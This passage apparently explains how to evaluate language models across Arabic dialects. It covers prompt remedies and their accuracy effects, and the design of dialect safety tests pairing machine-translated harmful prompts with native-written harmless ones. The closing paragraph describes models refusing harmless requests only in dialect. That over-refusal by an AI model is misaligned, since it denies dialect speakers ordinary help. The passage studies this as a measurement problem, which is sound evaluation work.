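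These are starting points, and interference between varieties can change the order. Distance measurements should use text like the users' own, because Saudi Arabic is close to Modern Standard Arabic in exam questions but much further from it in travel phrases.

Two simple remedies worked poorly for Altakrori and colleagues. Naming the dialect in the prompt lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average, perhaps because the added phrase made the question seem to be about the dialect. Translating the questions into English and then into MSA raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Translating them into English alone raised it by 5.6 points on average, but most of that gain came from two models that were already weak in Arabic.

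Safety tests in dialect need both harmful and harmless requests. Machine translation can supply many of the harmful ones. In *SalamahBench* (2026), native speakers rated 120 machine translations of harmful prompts from Modern Standard Arabic into Egyptian at 4.99 out of 5 for keeping the meaning and 4.59 for authentic dialect. Native speakers should write the harmless requests, using everyday words such as *khosh*, and each should be paired with a matching question in the standard language. If a model refuses only the dialect version, the dialect is probably the cause.
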